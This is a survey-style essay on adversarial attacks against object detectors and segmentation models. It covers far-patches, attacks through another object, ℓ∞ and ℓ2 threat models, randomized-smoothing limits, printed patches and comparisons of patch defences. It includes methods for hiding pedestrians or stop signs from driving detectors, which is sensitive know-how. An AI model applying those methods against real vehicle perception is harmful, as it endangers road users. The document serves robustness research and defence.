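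These patches lie fairly near their targets. For a box 100 pixels wide, the minimum starting distance is 20 pixels, so many of the patches would count as close-patches under ObjectSeeker's rule. Their effect also depends on the exact model. Patches computed for one version of Faster R-CNN reduced another version's mAP only from 64.7% to 61.6%.

### Attacks through another object

In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024), Li and Shafto ask whether an attacker could alter one object to make a detector fail on another. They imagine a man who puts a sticker on a bench, which causes a self-driving car to miss a stop sign and hit a pedestrian. He says the sticker is art, and because he never touched the sign, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent.

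Li and Shafto tested five detectors on COCO. In each image, they picked two correctly detected objects that did not overlap, then used the TOG attack to target the second by changing only pixels inside the first object's box. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer reported the second object with the right label in roughly the right place. Each detector was vulnerable to some attacks, even when each pixel value changed by at most 5% of the full range.

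Success depended strongly on the altered object's size and its distance from the target. Vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD when the altered object filled more than a quarter of the image and lay within a quarter of the image's length of the target, and the detector's original confidence in the target was below 50%. Those two attacks succeeded less often on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, but under the same conditions, an attack that aimed to cause any error disrupted the target more than 60% of the time on all three.

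Altering a real object disguises the attack, but for most combinations of detector and attack it worked less well than altering an arbitrary square of similar size at a similar distance. Vanishing attacks on YOLOv3 and SSD succeeded nearly every time when the square was more than half as long as the image and almost touched the target. Such a square covers a quarter of the image or more, which is a lot for an attacker to control unless the camera is close to the poster. Li and Shafto also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and did not test printed versions.

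### Changes on the other side of the image

Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, looked for effects over longer distances. They added noise only to the right half of driving images from KITTI and watched the detections on the left. They had no access to the detector's internals. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 101 noise patterns, and over 100 rounds it altered and recombined them, selecting for three things at once:

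- **Small changes,** measured by ℓ2 distance.
- **Damage,** measured by how well the new boxes overlapped the original boxes of the same class.
- **Distance** between the noise and the objects.

One experiment trained 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR and tested each on 16 images, with noise added to only one half of the image. In the other half, both detectors could miss objects, report objects that were not there, or change the size of a box. DETR's errors were worse than YOLOv5's, even with less noise. In one image, faint noise on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while noise strong enough to see did not visibly change YOLOv5's output.

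Doan and colleagues suspect that DETR's attention layers cause the effect, which fits how those layers work. The comparison is weaker evidence that YOLO is safe, because a genetic search that only observes outputs is a weak attack. Attackers who could compute gradients seriously disrupted YOLOv2 by changing a corner of the image and YOLOv3 by changing a neighbouring object. The study used 16 images per model, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is.

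*Generating and Predicting Output Perturbations in Image Segmenters* (Bozoukov, Doan and Donyanavard, 2025) repeats the search for segmentation, using YOLOv8 and DETR models that output each object's outline as well as its box. Noise on the right again made objects on the left disappear, and in the paper's example DETR lost more of them than YOLOv8 did. Some images withstood all the noise the search produced.

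Bozoukov and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which images noise would corrupt. It was right for 98% of test images that resembled its training images, but for only 51% of images taken from new camera angles. They do not report how often the noise succeeds, so the size of the risk for segmentation remains unclear.

### Should distant changes matter at all?

That changes far from an object should never affect its detection is a reasonable requirement on a detector's output. A stop sign is still a stop sign whatever hangs on the opposite wall, so a detector that misses the sign because of a change there has made an error.

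As a rule for building detectors, it is costly. A dozen blurred pixels may be a pedestrian if they stand on a crossing and a post if they stand in a field, and a detector that reads only those pixels cannot tell. Saha and colleagues measured the trade-off by changing how much context YOLOv2 could use. For each version they trained new corner patches. The mAP figures, in per cent, were:

| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean images | Corner patch |
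|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Narrow filters in the last layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Training on objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial training with 30-step patches | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 |

With narrow filters, each position in the late layers takes input only from the same position in the previous layer, so the receptive field stops growing. The corner patch then had no effect, but the detector lost 17 points on clean images. Not all of that loss came from missing context, because the network also had less capacity and large objects no longer fit in its receptive field.

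For each detected box, the penalty measures how much the score would respond to small changes at each position in an intermediate layer, and it discourages influence from positions outside the box. A large object therefore still gets a large window. Training with the penalty lowered performance on clean images by less than one point and recovered about 40% of the performance lost to the attack. The remaining weakness may arise because positions in the intermediate layer already combine information from pixels well beyond the box.

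On this benchmark, then, YOLOv2 could ignore much of the context with almost no loss in performance. That may not hold for small or half-hidden objects, where a detector needs context most. A weaker requirement is that no single small region far from the object may determine whether the detector finds it. A guarantee against far-patches requires exactly this, and still lets the detector use the rest of the scene as evidence.

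### The case for limiting changes to the object

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) argue for a narrower threat model, in which an attacker tries to hide their own car from an aerial camera that watches for cars by putting a printed patch on its roof. This attacker is realistic because they have access to the car and time to attach the patch, which then moves with the car. The harm is also limited to the attacker's own car, since everyone else's stays visible.

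A defence can be tailored to a narrow threat model. ARMOR first fine-tunes a detector as usual, then trains it on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and each car has a patch of random pixels. The last phase mixes the original images back in. The method needs no labels beyond the boxes, which helps when a site has only a few hundred images.

On 63 test images from a side street, Wang and colleagues measured YOLOv3's average confidence in the cars that were present, with 0.50 as the usual threshold for reporting one:

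| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original model | Patch made for the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The improvement is large, but with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20, some cars probably still fell below the threshold. When the team varied the attack, the strongest version reduced the average to 0.48. With real printed patches made for the original model, ARMOR's confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning.

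ARMOR also reports that training only on images with blackened backgrounds lowered AP on clean images from 100% to 64%, because the detector reported cars all over the unfamiliar background. Adding the original images back to the training set restored AP. A detector apparently needs to see streets without cars to learn what is not a car.

One test used YOLOv11n, a current small model, and a patch made for YOLOv3, also placed on the car. The patch lowered the model's confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning and left it at 0.68 with ARMOR. Most evidence about background patches comes from much older detectors.

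### The case against

The object-only limit assumes that attackers want to hide something they own. The corner patches and the bench show how an attacker could instead target a stranger by changing something the stranger never looks at. For example, a poster could make a car's detector miss a pedestrian who has no connection to the attacker. If a similar attack hid a stop sign and caused a crash, an inspector who checked the sign would find it untouched.

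An attacker may also have easier access to the surroundings than to the object itself. They can rent a billboard legally and without attracting attention, whereas tampering with a traffic sign is conspicuous and usually illegal. Doan and colleagues make a similar point about stickers on static objects beside the road.

Li and Shafto found that every type of attack succeeded less often at greater distances on every detector, and YOLOv2 kept most of its accuracy against the corner patch. An object-only guarantee therefore still has some value when the attacker can change the surroundings, but it does not cover cases in which the victim had no part.

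Wang and colleagues tested patches laid around a car, but made them only for the original model, because making them for the defended model would have taken over 600 times as much computation. ARMOR's confidence was 0.78, slightly higher than with a roof patch also made for the original model. This is encouraging for a defence that never trained against patches around the car, but an attacker who targets the defended model would be stronger.

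The right limit depends on whom the detector protects. If a camera counts cars, the main threat may well be drivers who hide their own. But for a car that must detect pedestrians, a threat model without close- and far-patches leaves out attackers who can cause serious harm. A more sensible minimum there is to let the attacker change one region anywhere in the image.

### Context as a defence

A detector's dependence on context helps an attacker who puts a poster elsewhere in the scene, but it can also expose an attack on the object itself. If stickers make a detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the image still contains the stop line, the crossing and the street name plate, which rarely appear with a speed limit sign. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to check the output of Faster R-CNN.

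The check links each proposed region to the other regions on the same object, other objects, the background, and the entire scene. It records each region's features and how this context modified them. A separate network for each class learns from clean images to compress and reconstruct these records. If the detector labels a region "speed limit" but the speed-limit network reconstructs its record badly, the check raises an alarm.

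Li and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had misclassified. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of clean regions caused a false alarm, the check caught 54% of the signs. It caught 74% at a 1% false alarm rate and 93% at 10%. Explicit context helped most at the strictest setting, where a version that used only each region's own features caught 33%. Even a 0.1% rate may be too high, because if the check ran on all of the roughly 300 proposals that Faster R-CNN examines per image, it would raise about 30 false alarms per 100 images.

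The tests also favoured the defence. The attacker knew the detector but did not try to fool the check at the same time. The threat model also left out attacks on the proposal stage on the grounds that none existed, although researchers had published one in 2018.

The check works because the attacker may alter only one object or one patch of background, which leaves the rest of the scene as reliable evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an attack that changed a horse's label made the check flag the unaltered rider as suspicious. Li and colleagues found such false alarms rare, but an attacker who can place patches around an object could try to cause them on purpose, or to make a false label fit its surroundings.

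## The case for and against limiting every pixel's change

If an attacker may change any pixel in the image, the threat model has to limit the size of the change. Most work on detectors and segmentation models borrows the ℓ∞ ball from image classification, often with ε = 8/255. Some of the good reasons for using it with classifiers do not hold for scenes with many objects.

### Why the ℓ∞ ball became standard

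The ball is specified by one number and allows the same change per value at every resolution. An ℓ2 limit of 3, by contrast, allows a change of about 1.5 steps per value in a 300 by 300 image but only 0.6 in a 1000 by 600 one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement for such norms but calls them a natural starting point because they are easy to compute and need no knowledge of the task.

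The ball is also easy to search. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point inside it. PGD computes how the model's loss responds to each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value, and repeats the process. PGD also works on detectors, but the attacker must choose which of the detector's losses to raise.

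A shared limit makes results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attacks within fixed balls.

The last reason is that if ε is small enough, every image in the ball should have the same label as the original, which matters because nobody can label every altered image by hand. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the ball as a way to spread labels to nearby images. They add that the researchers who introduced this test meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so.

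### When an attacker can erase the object

A detector can have a different correct answer for two images in the same small ball. Take a photograph x₁ of a street at dusk, with a distant pedestrian in front of a hedge, and a photograph x₀ of the same street without the pedestrian. Suppose the two differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. Their midpoint,

> m = (x₁ + x₀) / 2,

then differs from each by at most ε, so it lies in both balls. A guarantee against hiding at x₁ requires the detector to report a pedestrian in m, and a guarantee against fabrication at x₀ requires it to report none. No detector can satisfy both.

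With ε = 8/255, an attacker can erase any object whose pixel values are within 16 steps of its background's by moving both to the midpoint. For example, if a pedestrian's pixels are all 60 and those of the hedge behind are all 48, changing both to 54 makes the pedestrian disappear.

A more detailed background does not help. The attacker could darken this pedestrian by 8 steps and brighten the rest of the image by 4, which produces an image identical to the empty street except slightly brighter. A detector with a guarantee against hiding at x₁ must report a pedestrian in that image too. Giving up the guarantee against fabrication removes the contradiction, but the detector must then report people in some empty streets.

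A white van on the same road might have values around 230, compared with about 60 for the asphalt. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can reduce the contrast from 170 steps to 154, which makes no difference to a human viewer. The balls around the images with and without the van don't meet until ε reaches 85/255, compared with 6/255 for the pedestrian. Any single ε for this image is therefore either too large for the pedestrian or a very mild test for the van.

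Only the object's contrast matters in this calculation, but under an ℓ2 limit its size matters too. If the pedestrian is 12 pixels wide and 30 tall, removing it changes 1,080 colour values by 12 steps each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. Removing a van of 400 by 300 pixels takes a distance of about 400. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that an ℓ2 limit will cause this problem in any dataset with small objects, because a small change is enough to cover them.

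In segmentation, the contradiction affects only the labels of the pedestrian's 360 pixels. The other 599,640 labels in a 1000 by 600 image may still be certifiable, so a high percentage of certified pixels could hide that no certificate is possible for the pedestrian.

The strict argument holds only if every pixel value of the pedestrian lies within 2ε of the background, so a single reflective strip on the coat would keep the ε-balls from overlapping. The argument also does not establish how many objects are this faint, which depends on the dataset and the lighting. A sensible response would be to report results by contrast as well as by ε, and to exclude objects that the permitted change can remove.

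### Robustness to changes that matter

When the true label changes within the ball but the model's answer does not, Tramèr and colleagues call the error excessive invariance. They studied it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision dataset on which models had become robust to large changes. The images are almost pure black and white. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which may be enough to turn one digit into another.

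The team altered digits in two ways. An automated method found the most similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. At ε = 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

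One model was certified correct on 87% of test images at this ε. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed the wrong label for many of the altered images.

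Robust training made these errors more common. On automatically generated examples at ε = 0.3 that people labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while an adversarially trained one never did.

An ε of 0.4 is about 13 times as large as 8/255, so these figures do not carry over directly to photographs. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 that reliably fooled human labellers on small images. For classifiers, 8/255 therefore looks fairly safe, but changes well below these levels can erase a faint object in a street scene.

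A better measure of distance cannot fully solve the problem. To do so, it would always have to place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the recognition task, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### What real attackers can change

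Someone who puts a sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by far more than the usual norm ball allows, but could not change every pixel's value in the scene by a few steps. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting the whole image by one pixel, which people would barely notice, is a large change in any of these norms. At the edge of a white road marking, the shift can change a pixel's value by nearly the full contrast between the marking and the asphalt.

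Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model:

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, changed so that nobody can tell | No convincing case found |
| A given image, with its content preserved | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise past a camera and guards |
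| Anything with the required content | A spammer sends an advertisement |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone |

The usual limit on each pixel's change comes closest to the first row, for which the paper found no real system to attack. Stealth often helps an attacker, but one who cannot succeed invisibly can accept a visible change. In the paper's main example, an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it over instead of computing a subtle pattern for it. Either method works every time and needs no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway.

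They also tested an MNIST classifier that nobody had broken by changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.3. Changing only background pixels, by any amount, reduced its accuracy to zero while the digits stayed readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

Robustness within the ball can also make a model worse when nobody attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest weighting performance with and without an attack by how often attackers are present, and reproduce a comparison in which one defence for classifiers was better overall only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If mAP on clean images and under the classification attack is weighted the same way, Zhang and Wang's best adversarially trained detector outperforms the standard detector only if attackers alter more than about 47% of all images. However, this calculation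 treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker may choose a moment when an error causes a crash.

### Smoothing certificates and image size

Randomized smoothing gives very small ℓ∞ guarantees for large images. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d. With R = 0.64, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.42 of a step for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 0.12 of a step for one of 1000 by 600. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the original is the only image in either ball that such a file could hold.

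Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that changing the type of noise does not remove this dependence on d. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most frequent labels under noise, with p₁ at least one half. The largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify from these probabilities is at most

> σ / (2√(2d)) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ ).

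The theorem assumes that the noise on each value is independent and follows the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero with standard deviation σ. For a fixed σ, the certifiable radius must then shrink at least as fast as 1/√d. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius can be at most 2.24σ/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

The proof considers a classifier that adds up all d pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Random noise largely cancels in the sum, so it typically shifts the total by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the total by εd, which exceeds the noise's effect once ε is around σ/√d. A real detector may be nothing like this classifier, but label probabilities alone are not enough to show that.

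Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the limit to any noise distribution, including one that varies from image to image. When d is large, smoothing methods that use only the label probabilities under noise cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d. Neither result applies to certificates that use other information, such as the structure of the network's layers, and neither limits how robust a model might actually be.

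More noise would give a larger radius, but certifying 8/255 on a 1000 by 600 image requires an R of about 42. The largest radius available from 100,000 noisy copies is about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 11, while the image's values run only from 0 to 1. A detector can partly recover a large object from noise by averaging over its pixels, but for the pedestrian at dusk, averaging all 1,080 values would still leave noise seven times as strong as the contrast with the hedge.

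Some researchers report a similar limit for ℓ2 certificates, but the bound cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not force the ℓ2 radius to shrink as the dimension d grows at a fixed σ. The bound, by Wu and colleagues, contains both the factor 1/√d and the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise grows as σ√d and cancels that factor. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds noise in a space with fewer dimensions to enlarge the certified region. This discards statistically insignificant features of the data, which in a street scene could include a distant pedestrian.

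### A limit that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues keep the idea of a numerical limit but measure changes differently. They call a direction unsafe if moving an image far enough along it changes the true label. Their measure, Projected Displacement (PD), scores a change δ to an image x as

> PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is the distance it can move along u before the label changes. A score below 1 means that the change does not go far enough along any unsafe direction to reach a new label. In contrast to a norm, PD can give a change and its exact opposite different scores, and the same change can score differently on different images.

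With the exact measure, a classifier that is always right is also robust up to a score of 1, so robustness and correctness no longer conflict. But computing the exact measure requires knowing the true label of every possible image. The practical version takes up to 50 representative training images from each of the other classes, treats the direction from x to each one as unsafe, and sets g to half the distance. Moving x halfway to one of these images therefore scores at least 1.

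In one example, the team changed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. PD was 0.38 for extra colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that produced a different object. The harmful change had the highest PD, but a threshold of 1 would wrongly exclude the blur. The team also tested 30 kinds of distortion at five strengths on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and could choose a PD threshold that admitted most distortions and excluded typical changes that altered the label. No ℓ∞ threshold could do this, because many harmless distortions were as large in ℓ∞ size as changes that replaced the object.

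They then tested six robust classifiers with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, with and without an additional limit on PD. Adding the PD limit raised the best model's accuracy from 25% to 32% and the weakest model's from 4% to 17%. Muthukumar and colleagues take this as a sign that PD removes unsafe changes. The evidence is thin because, as defined, the test also limits PD to 16/255, which is far below 1 and so excludes many safe changes too. The test also used a standard ℓ∞ attack and then moved its result into the smaller set. An attack designed for that set might lower accuracy further.

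One variant of PD counts only pixels inside a segmentation mask. A change confined to the background scored 1.4 on ordinary PD and 0 on this variant. For a detector, the variant would miss attacks that can hide an object by changing only the background. A second, concept-based variant gives more weight to changes towards similar classes. The six classifiers scored almost the same on either variant as on ordinary PD.

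The experiments cover only classifiers, but PD might also handle erasure. If the unsafe direction for a pedestrian pointed toward an image of the same street without the pedestrian, the image halfway between the two would score 1, and a limit slightly below 1 would exclude it. However, this would require a matching image without the object for every object in every image.

### What the ball is still good for

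Limiting every pixel to a small change remains a useful test of stability even if no attacker would respect the limit. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 does not make a white van any less visible, so a detector that then misses the van has a fault worth knowing about. Gilmer and colleagues accept such non-security reasons for studying small changes, but object to presenting the results as protection against real attackers.

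A limit on every pixel's change can also describe an attacker who tampers with a digital image stream, but only if a larger change would be noticed, for example by an operator watching the same feed.

The ball models sensor rounding error well, since rounding to the nearest step never moves a value by more than half a step. It models random noise less well. If Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only two steps, about 114 of the 1.8 million values in a 1000 by 600 image will typically change by more than eight steps. Ordinary camera noise can therefore fall outside the 8/255 ball, though it does much less harm than a deliberate attack inside the ball.

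*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) limits its survey to norm-bounded changes, citing comparability. It excludes patches as a different threat model. This is reasonable for comparing defences, as long as readers don't treat the ranking as a measure of safety on the road.

### Evidence from 137 models

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies this measure to 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. It tested the detectors with two general-purpose attacks, PGD and a version that starts from the unaltered image, using ε = 8/255 and 20 steps. It did not test them under an ℓ2 limit. Each detector's score was the lower of its mAPs under the two attacks. The benchmark left out attacks designed for detectors because many work only on particular architectures, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss weaknesses specific to detection as a result.

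Detectors that did better on clean images also did better on blurred, noisy or foggy ones. They were not reliably better under attack, although a few recent models with large backbones were notably robust. Robustness to attacks showed no relation to robustness to these distortions, but the benchmark scored each detector on the distortion it handled worst, and motion blur and fog made those scores so low that differences were hard to see. An ℓ∞ score is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work in bad weather.

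The benchmark tested the segmentation models under both norms with PGD and two attacks designed for segmentation, SegPGD and CosPGD. It scored them by mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged over classes. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, almost every model failed completely. According to the benchmark, this setting is too strong for studying why some models are more robust than others.

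Models did somewhat better under the ℓ2 attacks, where those with higher clean scores also tended to be more robust. But the benchmark gives the ℓ2 limit as 64 without stating the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 ball of that radius around a 512 by 512 colour image contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, whose farthest points are only about 28 away. Better results under ℓ2 would then mean that the attack had not searched the larger ball properly. If 64 means 64/255, the radius is only about 0.25, and the attack was much weaker. Either way, the results don't show that the models resist ℓ2 changes better in general.

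Results at a smaller ε suggest that erased objects are not the main cause of the failures. Under 40 steps of PGD with ε = 2/255, one SegFormer model's mIoU was 3.8% and Mask2Former's was 0.35%. At this ε, the erasure argument covers only objects within four intensity levels of their background, which can hardly account for nearly all of the labelled regions. Mask2Former had looked slightly more robust than other models at 8/255, but the benchmark paper concludes from the 2/255 result that it is only harder to attack. Mask2Former also lacks the per-pixel loss that SegPGD and CosPGD need.

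Adversarial training can prevent part of this collapse. In earlier results collected by the benchmark, ten steps of CosPGD at 8/255 cut the mIoU of PSPNet, an older segmentation model, from 76.9% to 0.1%. With the better of two kinds of adversarial training, PSPNet scored 76.0% on clean images and 23.0% under the same attack. A newer model, UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, scored 75.2% on clean images after adversarial training and 34.6% under a stronger combination of attacks with 100 steps. A limit of 8/255 may be too harsh to rank ordinary models, but it does separate models trained to withstand it.

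## Patches, physical changes and image transformations as allowed perturbations

Stickers need their own perturbation set, as do changes such as a car turning or the light fading, because the ℓ∞ ball describes neither. Such changes alter much of the image by large amounts but follow a simple rule.

### The patch set

The earlier mask formula describes a patch attack if the attacker may choose the mask r, which is 1 inside the patch, from a permitted set R. The patch perturbation set is

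> A(x) = { (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ z : r in R, all values of z between 0 and 1 }.

Xiang and colleagues use this set for ObjectSeeker, with the mask's 0s and 1s swapped. Because the content z is unrestricted, a threat model only has to specify R, which means choosing the number, shape, size and location of the patches.

Adding a second patch makes R much larger. A square 42 pixels wide fits into a 416 by 416 image in 140,625 positions, and two such squares fit in about 10 billion combinations. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 VOC images. They could check only one in 2,500 combinations, so their results are estimates, not certificates. ObjectSeeker withstood the patches for 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they could overlap it. With a single patch covering 1% of the image, the figures on the full test set were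 58.9% and 18.0%. The defence used a coarser set of masks for two patches, which may explain part of the gap.

Shape mattered much less. Certified recall against over-patches stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for 1% rectangles with width-to-height ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. A certificate for a 1% square also holds for a circular sticker of 0.79%, which fits inside it.

### Size relative to the object

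A patch that covers 1% of a 416 by 416 image is about 42 pixels square. Xiang and colleagues found that 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in COCO are smaller than 1% of the image. A patch this size can completely cover many of these objects, though a long, thin one may stick out. A detector that misses a completely covered object has not made an error.

Certified recall still counts these objects as failures. One version of ObjectSeeker certified 18.0% of VOC objects and 15.5% of COCO objects against over-patches, which makes COCO look slightly harder. But if none of the objects below 1% can be certified, the certified share of the remaining objects is about 20% for VOC and 29% for COCO, which makes VOC look harder.

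The same patch is a mild test for large objects. In a 1000 by 600 image, a 1% patch is 77 pixels square, which is nearly 17 times the area of the 12 by 30 pixel pedestrian from the earlier example but only 5% of the area of the 400 by 300 pixel van. A limit set as a share of the image therefore has the same fault as a single ε.

For a patch attached to an object, it is better to limit the share of the object it covers than the share of the image. A sticker 30 centimetres wide on a sign 75 centimetres wide covers 16% of the sign's bounding box at any distance, while its share of the image falls by three quarters each time the distance doubles. Limiting the share of the image suits a sticker on the camera lens. Neither limit suits a poster beside the road, because its apparent size depends on its own distance from the camera.

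Altering even a small part of an object can change the right answer. A thin strip of paint can turn the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign into an 8, and the detector should then report 80.

*Natural AE* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) explicitly requires that people still understand what the object is. It contrasts this with an earlier attack on stop signs that needed changes so large that people could no longer recognise the sign. The paper's attack makes a printed road sign look worn by rain and sunlight, and it fooled detectors in up to 73% of indoor tests and 82% of outdoor tests. The paper also requires that the change not arouse suspicion, though not every attacker needs stealth. Recognisability is the right requirement for defining an error, but a proof cannot use it until it is expressed as a constraint on pixel values.

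### From a digital patch to a printed one

The attacker in the patch formula can choose new content for every frame. A printed patch keeps the same pattern while its appearance changes with the angle, distance and light. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the objective in roughly this form:

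> minimise over δ: average over x and t of L( paste(x, δ, t) ) + λ · TV(δ).

Here "paste" puts the pattern δ into image x after a random transformation t. L is low when the detector fails. TV sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns.

The resulting patch may fail in views that were rare during optimisation. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. This is how often the patch defeated an undefended YOLO detector:

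| Distance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | 0% |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

At long range the camera could not resolve the pattern, and close-ups had been rare in the optimisation.

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of patch at several distances, angles and light levels. The patches did less damage from farther away and in brighter light. Defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

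Printed attacks thus form a small part of the patch set. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates do not account for printing and lighting, and so are more conservative than necessary against a physical attacker. Restricting the set to printable patterns would probably allow more certificates, but the proof would need a model of the printer, the light and the camera, and would hold only if that model were accurate.

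### A physical threat model from 2026

Wu and colleagues (August 2026) allow visible patterns attached to a target, projected onto it or placed near it. The attacker cannot alter the digital image stream or change every pixel at will. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. The threat model excludes fabricated objects.

AdROD, the defence tested under this threat model, uses random numbers to generate new variants of the detector for each frame. It gives each variant a differently scrambled copy of the image, then combines their detections. The attacker may know everything except the random numbers. Unlike a certificate's guarantee, the protection therefore depends partly on keeping those numbers secret.

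Defences often handle only some of the many patterns the threat model covers. A detector trained on patched stop signs missed at most 19% of patched signs in synthetic tests, but rectangular patches on people still succeeded against it 68% of the time, almost the same as against the undefended detector. SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, cut the success rate of square patches on people from 59% to 12%, but that of rectangular ones only from 69% to 64%. AdROD kept the success rate below 30% for every target and patch type. When the attacker adapted to AdROD, the highest success rate on stop signs was 26%.

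Wu and colleagues also tested semi-transparent patterns that cover the whole sign. At 30% opacity, such an overlay can change a pixel value by up to 76 out of 255, far more than the usual ε. The patch set includes these overlays only if it allows a patch to cover the entire sign, and then no guarantee is possible. A set for overlays therefore needs to limit both the region and the opacity. AdROD outperformed the other defences up to 30% opacity, but stronger overlays impaired every detector.

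A missed sign in one frame may also be harmless. In the team's driving simulation, the car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. The patch therefore has to work in almost every frame to cause a missed stop, and a guarantee for single images does not reflect this.

### Testing patch defences on equal terms

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences in a common setup, mainly on detecting people, using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images with patches. Averaged over all detectors, AP under attack was 31% without a defence and about 76% with NutNet, PAD or NAPGuard. On their worst combinations of detector and attack, these three defences scored 56%, 41% and 47% respectively. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a vehicle.

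Many of these defences first find the patch, so they depend on what patches usually look like, but the formula does not require patches to look that way. Patches that resemble natural pictures were harder to find. The patch areas predicted by SAC had an overlap score of 21% with the actual patches in one ordinary attack, but only 0.07% in GNAP, an attack with natural-looking patches. With SAC, AP under GNAP was 73%, the same as without a defence.

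However, GNAP was a much weaker attack than the ordinary patches, which had reduced undefended AP to 37%. The improvement against GNAP was small partly because there was little lost AP to recover.

Two attacks designed for clothing, which the benchmark left out of its training data, were harder to defend against. SAC's AP was 4% against one of them and rose to 71% after retraining on the benchmark's other patches. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18% to 22% against the same attack. Training on a broad collection of patches can help, but the collection doesn't cover every perturbation the threat model allows.

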